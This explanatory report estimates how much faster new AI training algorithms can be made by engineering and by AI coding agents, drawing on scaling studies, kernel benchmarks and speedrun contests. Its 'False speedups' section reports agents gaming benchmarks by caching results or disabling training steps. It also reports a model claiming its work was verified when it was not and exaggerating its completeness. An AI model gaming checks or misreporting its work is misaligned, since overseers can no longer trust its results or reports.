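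Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to a typical large run of 2023, which used 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that size, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. The other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixtures of experts, which a published estimate credits with a factor of 2. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues used logarithms to calculate each change's share. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 per cent.

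The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 in the 2024 study, and it is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of at most 29 million parameters, using eight V100 chips for three days, and extrapolated the curves over several orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic, though he thinks the main point has considerable weight.

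If that point is right, much of the apparent progress in methods after 2017 came from using one invention, the transformer, in larger runs. A modern mixture of experts seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM as budgets grow, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at the initial factor of 2. For a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from better methods over about a decade might be 20 times, less than the 32 times that chips would have gained from Moore's law (a doubling every two years).

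The saving assumed for mixtures of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies, one that found a 7-fold saving at 10²² operations and one that found a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the saving grew with the size of the run, which suggests that Gundlach and colleagues left out a third change that depends on scale.

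Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar result from another small experiment, on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, a newer position encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations, so part of this gain presumably comes from better code. Josephson estimates the gain from the transformer itself at 10 to 50 times in large runs.

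### A ceiling on optimisation

Byrnes uses these results to ask how much further a method can improve once it works, as part of a debate about takeoff. Apart from the transformer and the correct balance of text and network size, Byrnes credits changes to the core learning algorithm with perhaps a tenfold gain in efficiency since 2018. That estimate includes a factor of 2 or 3 from mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 from the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about 2 from those they didn't. It excludes gains from better data and from techniques that let models read longer texts.

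Byrnes has a separate category, "optimizations", for engineering for particular hardware, such as faster kernels, ways of dividing the work among chips, and shorter number formats. Byrnes thinks such work could make a "sufficiently early slapdash implementation" run about 20 times faster with the same method on the same machines. Many months later, after engineers have made the easy improvements, perhaps a factor of 3 would remain. For example, in 2024 an entrant in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, gained 9 per cent by installing a newer version of PyTorch.

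These gains can't continue at a steady yearly rate, because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent and a number can't have fewer than one bit. If a good training program reaches 40 per cent utilisation, a 20-fold gain implies a starting utilisation of 2 per cent, and a 3-fold gain implies about 13 per cent. Both starting points are plausible given the utilisation of real programs, but neither was measured. Byrnes admits having no experience training language models and asked readers for corrections.

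### Why utilisation can stay flat

Large training runs have used roughly the same share of their chips' capacity for years. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed runs from 2019 to 2025, all of which used between 30 and 55 per cent. Byrnes thinks engineers were working hard just to keep that share steady.

Suppose a company's program runs at 40 per cent utilisation, and the company buys chips with three times the peak speed. Memory and the links between chips have improved less, so the unchanged program reaches only 15 per cent utilisation on the new chips. It runs at 0.45 times the old chips' peak speed, barely faster than the 0.40 it reached before. After a year of work, engineers get utilisation back to 40 per cent, which makes the program 2.7 times faster on the new chips. But the company's records show the same utilisation in both years and chips that are three times as fast, so the whole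 improvement seems to come from better hardware.

FlashAttention went through this cycle when programmers moved it from the A100 to the H100. Larger clusters have the same effect as faster chips, because each chip spends more time exchanging results with the others.

This makes double counting likely, which Byrnes gives as part of the explanation for Amodei's figure of 4 times a year. In Byrnes's example, a company at 60 per cent utilisation buys more chips, falls to 40 per cent because of the extra communication, and gets back to 60 through clever programming. The company might record the recovery as an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times. If it had doubled its chips, its useful computing would only have doubled, but multiplying 2 for the chips by 1.5 for the programming gives 3. Shorter number formats cause similar confusion. Engineers may work for months to make training succeed with 8-bit numbers,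 but the saving is only available on a chip that supports them, so an outsider would attribute the saving to the chip.

For a new algorithm, the relevant comparison is between the speed of its first program and that of a well-made one on the same chips. Flat utilisation across six years of large training runs doesn't measure this difference, because specialists had already tuned the programs used in all those runs.

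### From GPT-2 to nanochat

Byrnes checks these guesses against a real fall in cost. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which came to about $43,000 at the rental price then of $8 per chip per hour. Nanochat, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs $73. The price fell about 600 times in seven years, or by half every nine months.

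| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 times |
| Better code and other optimisations | 2.5 times |
| Better data | 8 times |
| Product | 600 times |

Only the total comes from actual prices. The hardware factor is based on an assumed 30 per cent annual rise in operations per dollar, the average trend according to Epoch AI. Byrnes guessed the other three factors so that they would multiply to the remaining 100. If better data had cut the price by a factor of 4 instead of 8, better code could have cut it by a factor of 5.

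A difference in training text supports the guess for data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, whereas nanochat learned from a collection that its makers had selected for educational value. Educational text should be especially useful for the tests of knowledge and reasoning used in the comparison.

On a logarithmic scale, better code accounts for about a seventh of the total saving in this split. One commenter doubted that optimisation could have produced a tenfold gain, pointing out that most of a transformer's work is large matrix multiplication, which was already efficient in 2019. GPT-2 also ran on TPUs, which the commenter said use more of their capacity on such work than graphics processors do. OpenAI's program was therefore a competent baseline. The factor of 2.5 is a guess at how much a professional team's code could still be improved,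 and a researcher's first prototype could have much more to gain.

### Disputes about the size of the gains

The commenter who listed the utilisation figures argued from them that optimisation could give gains of at most about 2 times, not 20. That limit is fair when comparing the best large training runs of different years, but it doesn't apply to a slapdash first program. Byrnes rewrote the essay to separate the two comparisons.

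The same commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations. The untested ones include Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters that the commenter credits with a factor of about 2, and several changes to mixtures of experts. Gundlach replied that the study was meant to explain progress only up to mid-2023, and that many of the listed methods came later. Byrnes raised the estimate for the learning algorithm from 3–5 times to 10 times, partly in response.

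The commenter and Byrnes also disagreed about Gopher, a language model that DeepMind built in 2021. According to the commenter, it matched two public families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the computing. No published change of method seemed to explain this, so the commenter took it as evidence of large gains that researchers outside the company couldn't see. Byrnes thought better data was at least as likely an explanation, since Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the data and the methods both differed.

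Another reader argued that the estimate should count reinforcement learning after pretraining as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. That is correct when efficiency is measured by test scores, and it helps explain why estimates based on tests are higher than those based on perplexity. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before they answer.

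Companies may also have better evidence of fast progress than outsiders. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains and suggests how a company might calculate them. In a made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It estimates from smaller tests that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the yearly gain is about 3.3 times.

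Some of that gain might exist only because the new run was larger. To remove this effect, the company could test the new methods at the old size of 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, the gain at constant size is 2.5 times. The correction is small because the runs grew only threefold between the two measurements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared methods across many orders of magnitude. The rapid gains found by a company that measures its progress every year could therefore be mostly real. But this calculation counts operations, so even a true gain of 10 times a year would not show how much time the company's engineers saved by writing better code.

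## How fast AI agents now do this engineering

AI agents can shorten the time a team needs to bring a program close to its chip's roofline limit, though no code can exceed that limit. An agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and tries again with little human help. Performance engineering suits agents well because each attempt can be timed, so an agent can tell whether a change helped without asking anyone.

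### Anthropic's speedup test

Anthropic has asked successive versions of its model Claude to speed up the same program, which trains a small language model. For each attempt, Anthropic records the speedup of the fastest program that passes all the correctness tests, and it averages these speedups over about 30 attempts. It estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

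Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, gives results for ten models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same network, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards.

| Claude model | Speedup in the original test | Speedup in the June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 3.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Opus 4.1 | 2.8 times | 3.3 times |
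| Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 times | 6.6 times |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times | 16.5 times |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.1 times | 30.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 times | 35.5 times |
| Mythos Preview | 42.4 times | 60.8 times |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.8 times | 50.7 times |
| Opus 4.8 | | 32.6 times |
| Mythos 5 | | 69.6 times |

Mythos Preview has two figures because Anthropic found a bug in the test. Training time depends on the machine's main processor, but the original tests ran on whichever of several processor types the system assigned. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated the test for all ten models on a single processor type.

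A different processor can change the speedup as well as the running times. Suppose the original program uses only one core and takes 100 seconds, while the agent's version uses every available core. With 8 cores the agent's version might take 2.5 seconds, a speedup of 40. With 16 cores the same code might take 1.25 seconds, a speedup of 80.

The bug would have distorted the comparison between the two strongest models. Mythos 5 looks 64 per cent better than Mythos Preview going by the older model's original score, but only 14 per cent better when both run on the same processor.

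Even with the bug fixed, agents improved quickly. The average speedup rose from 4 times for Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, to 61 times for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The small further rise to 70 times in June could mean either that the two latest models are similar or that little speed is left to gain in this program.

The score also depends on how long an agent keeps trying. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, its predecessor, because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7.

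Anthropic originally used this test and several others to rule out danger, because a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up AI research much. Mythos 5 passed the highest human threshold on all but one of the tests, so they can no longer be used that way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the company did not run the tests for those models.

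### How the starting code determines the speedup

Speedups don't accumulate evenly with effort, so a speedup of 70 times may not represent many days of human work, even though 4 times takes a person most of a day. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to write a faster kernel. On the hard version, Anthropic equates a speedup of 4 times with one hour of human effort, 200 times with eight hours and 300 times with 40 hours. The seven hours after the first therefore make the kernel another 50 times faster, and the next 32 hours add only a factor of 1.5. Mythos 5's best attempt reached 431 times.

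Eight hours of human work correspond to a 200-fold speedup in the kernel test and about a 4-fold speedup in the training test. The difference must come mainly from the tasks, since Anthropic measures the same kind of effort in both. The kernel test's starting program contains much more waste that is easy to remove.

Agents gain far less on code that is already good. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) describes an experiment by NVIDIA and Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The companies took 235 kernel problems from more than 124 published models for text, images, audio and video. One agent planned the work and assigned it to others, which wrote kernels, then tested and timed them on 27 B200 chips. The agents worked for three weeks without human help, using about two and a half days of chip time per problem.

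The new kernels were on average 1.38 times faster than PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimised. This average is the geometric mean, the 235th root of the product of all 235 speedups. With this average, a doubling and a halving of speed cancel out, whereas the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which would wrongly count as a speedup.

The agents beat the baseline on 149 of the problems and more than doubled the speed on 45. If they had matched the baseline on the other 86, the average speedup on the 149 would have been about 1.66 times.

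Three of the problems show how much the result depends on the competition:

- For one form of attention, the agents' kernel was 1.84 times as fast as a version that people had tuned, and close to the limit of the hardware.
- For a step in a mixture of experts with 4-bit numbers, they gained 1.39 times over the PyTorch baseline. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so their kernel compares each result with a list of thresholds worked out beforehand, and skips the separate steps of scaling and rounding.
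- For ordinary matrix multiplication, they reached 86 per cent of the speed of NVIDIA's own library, though they beat it by up to 9 per cent on some small matrices.

The last result matters most for a new algorithm, because replacing its library calls with the agents' kernel would usually slow it down.

The attention kernel also did little to speed up the program around it. When Lin and colleagues put it into a widely used system for running language models, the wait for the first word of an answer fell by 3 per cent. Attention takes only 2 to 5 per cent of that wait. By Amdahl's law, a kernel 1.84 times as fast should save at most 2.3 per cent, so the measured 3 per cent is a little high and may include variation between runs.

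Together AI reports a similar margin over expert code in *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*. Its agents rewrite and merge the kernels that a model uses to produce text. On a B200, the smallest Llama 3.2 model produced 2,118 tokens per second with the agents' kernels. It produced 1,649, or 22 per cent fewer, with the company's hand-written megakernels, each of which combines many operations in a single kernel. Together AI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to AI models, but people who knew the hardware well wrote the baseline.

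An agent's speedup depends partly on how much room for improvement its starting code has, so the gap between 70 times and 1.4 times doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are more skilled than Cursor's. Suppose better code could make some program at most 100 times faster. After one agent speeds up the original 70 times, a second agent can gain at most another factor of 100/70, or 1.43, even if it is far more capable. KernelAgent, the PyTorch tool that made a slow memory-bound kernel 4.9 times faster, started from code that was better optimized than what Anthropic's agents started with, but less optimized than what Cursor's did.

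A team with a newly working algorithm will usually be closer to the first agent's position than to the second's, except in the steps that already use tuned libraries.

### Contests that people have already worked on

The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, gives agents an unusually well-tuned starting point. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the successive records, most of which cut the time by less than 3 per cent. Four records in a row changed only the communication between chips and the version of PyTorch, and together they cut the time from 180.8 to 173.8 seconds, or about 4 per cent.

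By October 2026 the record was 39.9 seconds. Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds by giving the network hints, retrieved from stored text, about which token tends to follow a given short sequence. That sixfold gain is larger than all the other improvements since 2025 combined. It came from a new method, because after years of competition better code could no longer have produced a gain close to that size.

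Agents at first did badly at this contest. METR, an organisation that measures how much AI systems can do by themselves, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It looked for each model's expenditure horizon, the spending level above which an agent costs more than people for the same progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best horizons were a few thousand dollars. People had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the contest, and the agents barely advanced the record.

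Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models in a variant of the contest where the agent tries to improve the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the network's parameters. The score is the number of training steps needed, so better methods can improve it but faster code can't. Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap between the starting program and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent.

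The result is less dramatic because that gap is small. The published percentages imply that the starting program needed about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600, so people had reduced the steps by a factor of 1.27. Fable 5 reduced them to 2,726, a factor of 1.21. It saved about 280 steps on the first day and about 280 more over the next 7.7 days, so its daily savings fell to about an eighth of the first day's.

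*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar difference between model generations in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training. The starting program made 10.5 passes through the images, more than it needed, and both models cut this to between 9 and 9.75, which saved 7 to 14 per cent of the work without any new idea. In its best run, Fable changed the network as well as the code. It merged kernels in the optimiser and recorded sequences of kernels so that they took less time to launch.

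METR now tests models before release with Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, its own restricted version of the nanoGPT contest. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this judgment mainly on the contest and on information from Anthropic. But METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

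### Hours saved

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study of how much sooner an engineer finishes a job, which none of these scores measures. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to make the script as fast as the others made it in eight, so the newer model made the work 1.8 times faster.

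The study shows that better agents save time even when a person directs them. It compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how long the job takes without AI. In Anthropic's test, where agents work alone, the average speedup from Mythos 5 was 2.3 times that from Opus 4.6. That figure compares how fast the finished programs run, while METR's 1.8 compares hours of work.

AI research as a whole has sped up less than performance engineering. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was helping substantially with well-defined tasks, but had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Most of the benefit was in carrying out engineering work, with less in deciding what to work on. In August Anthropic noted early signs of possible acceleration, but in September it still saw no sustained doubling.

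Some teams may also be unable to use the best agents for this work. Fable 5 has filters that detect attempts to build leading language models, including work on pretraining programs, training across many machines and AI chips. In Anthropic's apps, requests that trigger the filters go to an Opus model instead. Anthropic expects the filters not to affect most AI research, so a small group tuning an experimental algorithm would probably not notice them, but a group preparing to train a large language model with that algorithm might.

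### False speedups

An agent that has to reduce a program's running time may find ways to lower the measured time without making the program better. For example, a benchmark may time a kernel by running it many times on the same input. A kernel that caches its first answer and returns it on every later run will look extremely fast, although it has stopped doing the calculation.

Lin and colleagues caught such tricks by comparing each kernel's time with the fastest time the hardware allows. Their benchmark throws out any result that appears faster than a B200 can run. This catches only the most extreme cases. If a correct kernel runs at a tenth of the limit, a version that skips half the work could appear twice as fast and still reach only a fifth of the limit. The benchmark therefore also needs to check the answers.

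In its training test, Anthropic counts a time only if the program passes every correctness test, but those tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Cursor's agents tuned some kernels for the exact matrix sizes in the problem. That is legitimate if the sizes never change, but the measured speedup may not hold for other sizes, so a user with different ones would have to test the kernel again.

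Training contests allow subtler tricks because the target is usually a single final score. In METR's tests of older models on the nanoGPT contest, agents repeatedly tried shortcuts such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish. According to The Decoder, these gave good test results but would have been useless in practice. The CIFAR essay's title also mentions specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

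Small speedups can also be measurement errors. When the nanoGPT contest changed its timing method, the existing record's time rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds, though the program was the same. That 2 per cent difference was larger than many of the improvements that later counted as records. The CIFAR comparison reduces such errors by running every solution 200 times.

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence that a speedup is real. In one session Anthropic describes, Claude presented a set of changes as verified by that night's run, although it had edited the code after the run. The engineer had to press it to run the final version from start to finish. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 still often exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims.

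The FlashRNN tests showed that matching kernel outputs isn't enough, so a team with a new learning algorithm also has to compare networks trained to the end with the old and the new code. This comparison takes as long as training with the old code. An agent might write a much faster program in an afternoon, but if the original takes a week to train a network, the team would still have to wait a week for the comparison unless it had saved the results of an earlier run.

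## Estimating the speedup left in a new algorithm

Human programmers also report speedups that shrink when someone checks them. This is usually because they compared their program with a slow one, or on terms that happened to favour their own, and rarely because they cheated. Anyone applying published figures to a new prototype has to allow for this first.

### Biases in published speedups

*Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991), the classic list of misleading comparisons, is a satire that gives mock advice to people selling parallel computers, based on papers and talks from the time. Bailey tells them to time their program against code on a Cray, then the leading supercomputer, after removing the directives that let the code use the Cray's vector hardware. They should compare their own 32-bit results with other people's 64-bit results, and present the speed of one inner kernel as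 the speed of the whole application. If forced into a direct comparison, they should pick an obsolete program on an obsolete machine. They should also time their own program on an empty computer and the rival's on a busy one.

Reporting was still poor 24 years later. *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) examined 120 papers from three leading conferences and found that readers often couldn't tell whether an improvement was real or due to chance. In machine learning, the survey *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) concluded that papers "rarely make satisfactory comparisons" of speed.

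The best evidence on weak baselines comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. Some compared the network with an inefficient method. Others compared a rough answer from the network with a very accurate one from the standard solver, which would have been faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the neural network.

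The same review suggests that failures go unpublished. Of the 82 articles it found that compared speeds, only four reported that the neural network was slower. The ten re-tests make it hard to believe that machine learning is really faster that often.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, measured how much each unfair condition in a comparison adds to the claimed speedup. Topology optimisation means deciding where to put material in a part to make it, for example, as stiff as possible. They re-tested a neural network that generates such designs and corrected the unfair conditions one at a time.

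| Comparison with the classical program | Speedup of the neural network |
|---|---|
| Published timings | 134 times |
| Both programs on the same machine | 78.6 times |
| Classical program rewritten efficiently | 18.6 times |
| Classical program stopped once its design is equally good | 3.5 times |

The different machines account for a factor of 1.7, the slow classical code for 4.2, and the unequal quality for 5.4. Yang and Wang chose the stopping point in the last row after the runs, which gives the classical program its best case. For a second neural method, rewriting the classical program efficiently cut the speedup by a factor of up to 20, partly by moving it to a graphics processor. Of six other methods they re-ran, two kept their advantage, one kept part of it, one turned out slower, and two could not be compared fairly.

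A speedup can also depend on the machine. *KernelBenchX* (2026) timed AI-written kernels on several graphics processors and compared them with ordinary PyTorch code. A typical kernel's speedup was about twice as large on the best chip as on the worst, and in the most extreme case it was 21 times as large. Of the correct kernels, 18 per cent were slower than PyTorch on an NVIDIA A100 and 76 per cent were slower on an NVIDIA L20.

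On the same benchmark, the median speedup of correct AI-written kernels is 1.0008 times, or practically nothing. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which uses stricter tests, the average kernel is slower than PyTorch, and the real gains come from merging steps limited by memory. The agents that Cursor ran for three weeks averaged a speedup of 1.38 times, but they could test and revise each kernel many times.

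Audits of individual kernels find considerable error as well. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) re-timed 132 AI-written kernels with a median claimed speedup of 1.28 times and measured a median of 1.09. Li and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the claims were inflated, because machines and inputs differed. Only 22 kernels passed every check. Most failures had called library routines for work they were supposed to do themselves, which breaks the rules of the exercise but doesn't matter to someone who only wants a fast program. Another 24 gave wrong answers. Li and colleagues also timed the original program against itself before measuring any speedup, and in 394 of 577 cases the timings were too unstable to support a speedup figure.

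The number of kernels that count as wrong depends on the requirements. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) re-examined 2,638 kernels that had passed another system's tests, and 62 per cent broke at least one requirement. Nearly 40 per cent failed checks that make no allowance for rounding, mostly by mishandling infinite or undefined numbers. Without the check for those numbers, that share falls to 9 per cent. Most of these faults would not affect a training run that never produces such numbers.

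Careless checking can also hide real gains. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a timing loop that let the chip sit idle between trials. The chip therefore lowered its clock speed, and the researchers mistakenly withdrew a real speedup.

A speedup measured against a weak baseline can still help predict how much faster a prototype could be made. If a paper's baseline was slow, ordinary research code, the reported speedup exaggerates the merits of the new method but may show quite accurately how slow such code is. The same speedup applies to a new prototype only if the prototype is about as inefficient as the baseline, so the first step is to find out how inefficient the prototype is.

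### Why separate gains do not multiply

Multiplying the speedup factors of individual improvements can overestimate the total speedup, because two improvements may remove the same waste and the parts that neither one touches limit the total. In the following made-up program, one training step takes 100 milliseconds.

| Change | Starting kernels (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Reading data (ms) | Total (ms) | Speedup |
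|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 25 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Merge kernels | 7 | 25 | 5 | 37 | 2.7 |
| Record the sequence of kernels | 3.5 | 25 | 5 | 33.5 | 3.0 |
| Merge and record | 0.35 | 25 | 5 | 30.35 | 3.3 |
| Faster arithmetic | 70 | 2.5 | 5 | 77.5 | 1.3 |
| Record and faster arithmetic | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 11 | 9.1 |

Merging the kernels makes the algorithm 2.7 times faster, and recording them makes it 3.0 times faster. Doing both makes it 3.3 times faster, rather than the 8.1 times expected from multiplying the two speedups, because both reduce the time spent starting kernels and either one alone removes nearly all of it.

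Multiplying the separate speedups can also underestimate the combined one. Faster arithmetic alone makes the program only 1.3 times faster, because it spends most of its time on other things. Recording alone makes it 3.0 times faster, so the product is 3.9, but the two together make it 9.1 times faster. Once recording lets kernels start quickly, arithmetic takes up most of the remaining time, so speeding it up helps more.

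The safe approach is to estimate how long each part will take after all the changes, add up those times, and divide the old total by the new one. Multiplying speedup factors gives the right total only if each was measured with all the earlier changes in place, as Leiserson did with the matrix program. Without such measurements, multiplying can also give the wrong total for changes of method, as Gundlach and colleagues found with their retro transformer.

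### A procedure for one prototype

One formula combines the chip's limit with Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (*f* + *u*/*U*)

Here *u* is the program's present utilisation, *U* is the utilisation that good code could reach, and *f* is the share of the present running time that engineering can't shorten or overlap with the arithmetic. The week-long prototype described earlier has 1 per cent utilisation and spends 5 per cent of its time preparing data, so perfect code (*U* = 1) would give a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 17 times.

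The first step is to record the prototype's language, chip and number format, and how many of the chip's cores it uses. Whether the rest of the machine is idle also matters, because extra cores help only if nothing else is using them. If the program will move to a different chip, measuring *u* against the new chip's peak includes the gain from moving in the formula.

The utilisation, *u*, is the time the algorithm's operations would take at the chip's peak speed divided by the time the algorithm actually takes. At six operations per parameter per token, a network with 1 billion parameters needs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations to learn from 4.8 billion tokens. A Rubin chip at its BF16 peak would take two hours, so a prototype that takes 100 hours has a utilisation of 2 per cent.

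The next step is to find the parts of the program that won't get faster. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, shows how much goes into reading files, running a simulator or waiting for a web page. The number of steps that must happen in order also limits the speedup. If a method needs a billion such steps, and starting a kernel for each takes at least 2.5 microseconds, the program will take at least about 42 minutes. Engineers can avoid that limit only by putting the whole loop inside one kernel, as Kalchbrenner and colleagues did for WaveRNN, their simpler replacement for WaveNet.

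*U* is the hardest value to estimate. It depends mainly on whether engineers can express the work as large, dense matrix multiplications. If they can, 40 per cent is a reasonable target, or about 20 per cent for a job spread over thousands of chips. If memory limits the speed, the roofline model gives a lower value. If the work is sparse and scattered, and nobody sees how to rearrange it, the best guess for *U* may be only a little above *u*.

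Custom hardware is best left until the end, because it arrives later than better code and speeds up only the work the chip takes over. If the 100-hour prototype has five hours of unavoidable waiting, and its arithmetic takes another five hours at 40 per cent utilisation, good code cuts the job to ten hours. A custom chip that does the arithmetic ten times faster then cuts it to five and a half hours, a further speedup of only 1.8 times.

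### Three worked prototypes

The estimates below are this report's own, based on the cases described so far and a good deal of judgement. The middle figure is about as likely to be too high as too low, and perhaps one prototype in ten would fall below the range and one in ten above it. Each prototype takes 100 hours before tuning, and tuning doesn't change its results.

The program is single-threaded Python and runs on an ordinary processor. It spends 95 hours in Python loops that carry out the new part of the method, four hours in NumPy and one hour reading files.

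In the low case, each step of the loop depends on the one before, so the program can't use many cores. Rewriting it in C makes the loops 30 times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The job then takes a little over eight hours, which is about 12 times faster than before, and the table rounds this to 10. The recommendation program in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* became about 100 times faster when rewritten in C, but the new part took up nearly all of its running time.

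In the middle case, engineers turn the loops into array operations on a graphics processor. If the loops become 1,000 times faster, the NumPy steps become 20 times faster, and reading the files takes three minutes, the job takes about 20 minutes. This speedup of roughly 300 times is between the 250 and 670 times that researchers reported after moving simple Python games to graphics processors.

The high case is a program whose loops turn out to be almost entirely dense arithmetic. Leiserson's 53,292-fold gain would cut a 100-hour run to seven seconds. A program can easily spend that long starting up and loading its data, so a gain of 10,000 times, which would cut the run to 36 seconds, is a more sensible upper estimate.

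These are gains in time, and the savings in money can be smaller. If the graphics processor costs ten times as much per hour as the old machine, a 300-fold speedup makes the job 30 times cheaper.

**Framework code on a graphics processor at 2 per cent utilisation.** The network with 1 billion parameters in the example above is written in ordinary PyTorch. If good code raises utilisation to 40 per cent and 5 per cent of the old time is unavoidable, the formula gives a gain of 10 times. A method that suits the chip badly might reach only 10 per cent utilisation, with 10 per cent of the old time unavoidable, and gain about 3 times. With 50 per cent utilisation and no unavoidable time, the gain is 25 times.

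Larger gains from similar code don't contradict this range, because that code must have started at a lower utilisation. Code that uses 2 per cent of the chip can be made at most 50 times as fast. FlashKAT is 86.5 times as fast as the original, so the original must have used less than 1.2 per cent.

Tuned code that runs at 40 per cent utilisation can be made at most 2.5 times faster. Raising utilisation to 50 per cent would make it 1.25 times faster, and a project that found almost nothing left to improve might gain 5 per cent. Doubling the speed would require the whole program to run at 80 per cent utilisation, about what NVIDIA's library reaches on matrix multiplication alone. A doubling is still possible, since training with FlashAttention was 1.7 times faster than with NVIDIA's own tuned software.

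| Prototype | Low | Middle | High | Time for engineers to reach the middle figure | Time for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-threaded Python | 10 times | 300 times | 10,000 times | 1–2 months | 1–5 days |
| PyTorch at 2% utilisation | 3 times | 10 times | 25 times | 2–4 months | 1–2 weeks |
| Tuned code at 40% | 1.05 times | 1.25 times | 2 times | 6–12 months | 1–3 months |

The times assume one or two skilled engineers for the Python and PyTorch programs and a small team for the tuned one. Larger gains take less time because the largest kinds of waste are also the easiest to find, as in Anthropic's kernel test.

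The times for agents are the least certain figures in the table. Most of the evidence comes from contests that supplied a correctness test, but somebody has to write the tests for a new algorithm. The final comparison with the old code also adds about four days for these prototypes, unless the team has saved results. For the Python program, the comparison could take longer than the rewriting.

If the work already runs well on a graphics processor, a custom chip might then make the arithmetic another 2 to 10 times faster, with 4 as a middle guess. That guess is also this report's own, and it relies on Google's projection for its Frozen v2 chip. Sparse methods could gain more, because graphics processors are poorly suited to them. Judging by the lead times of recent chips, the first custom chips would arrive one to two and a half years after the algorithm stopped changing.

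### Where the factor of 1,000 holds

The 2014 LessWrong commenter expected engineers to make a first AI system 1,000 times faster in perhaps two years. Of the three prototypes, only the Python program could be sped up that much. A 1,000-fold speedup falls between its middle and high estimates, so it is plausible if most of the work can run in parallel and very little of the running time is fixed. In that case, engineers would probably need months rather than two years, and agents perhaps weeks.

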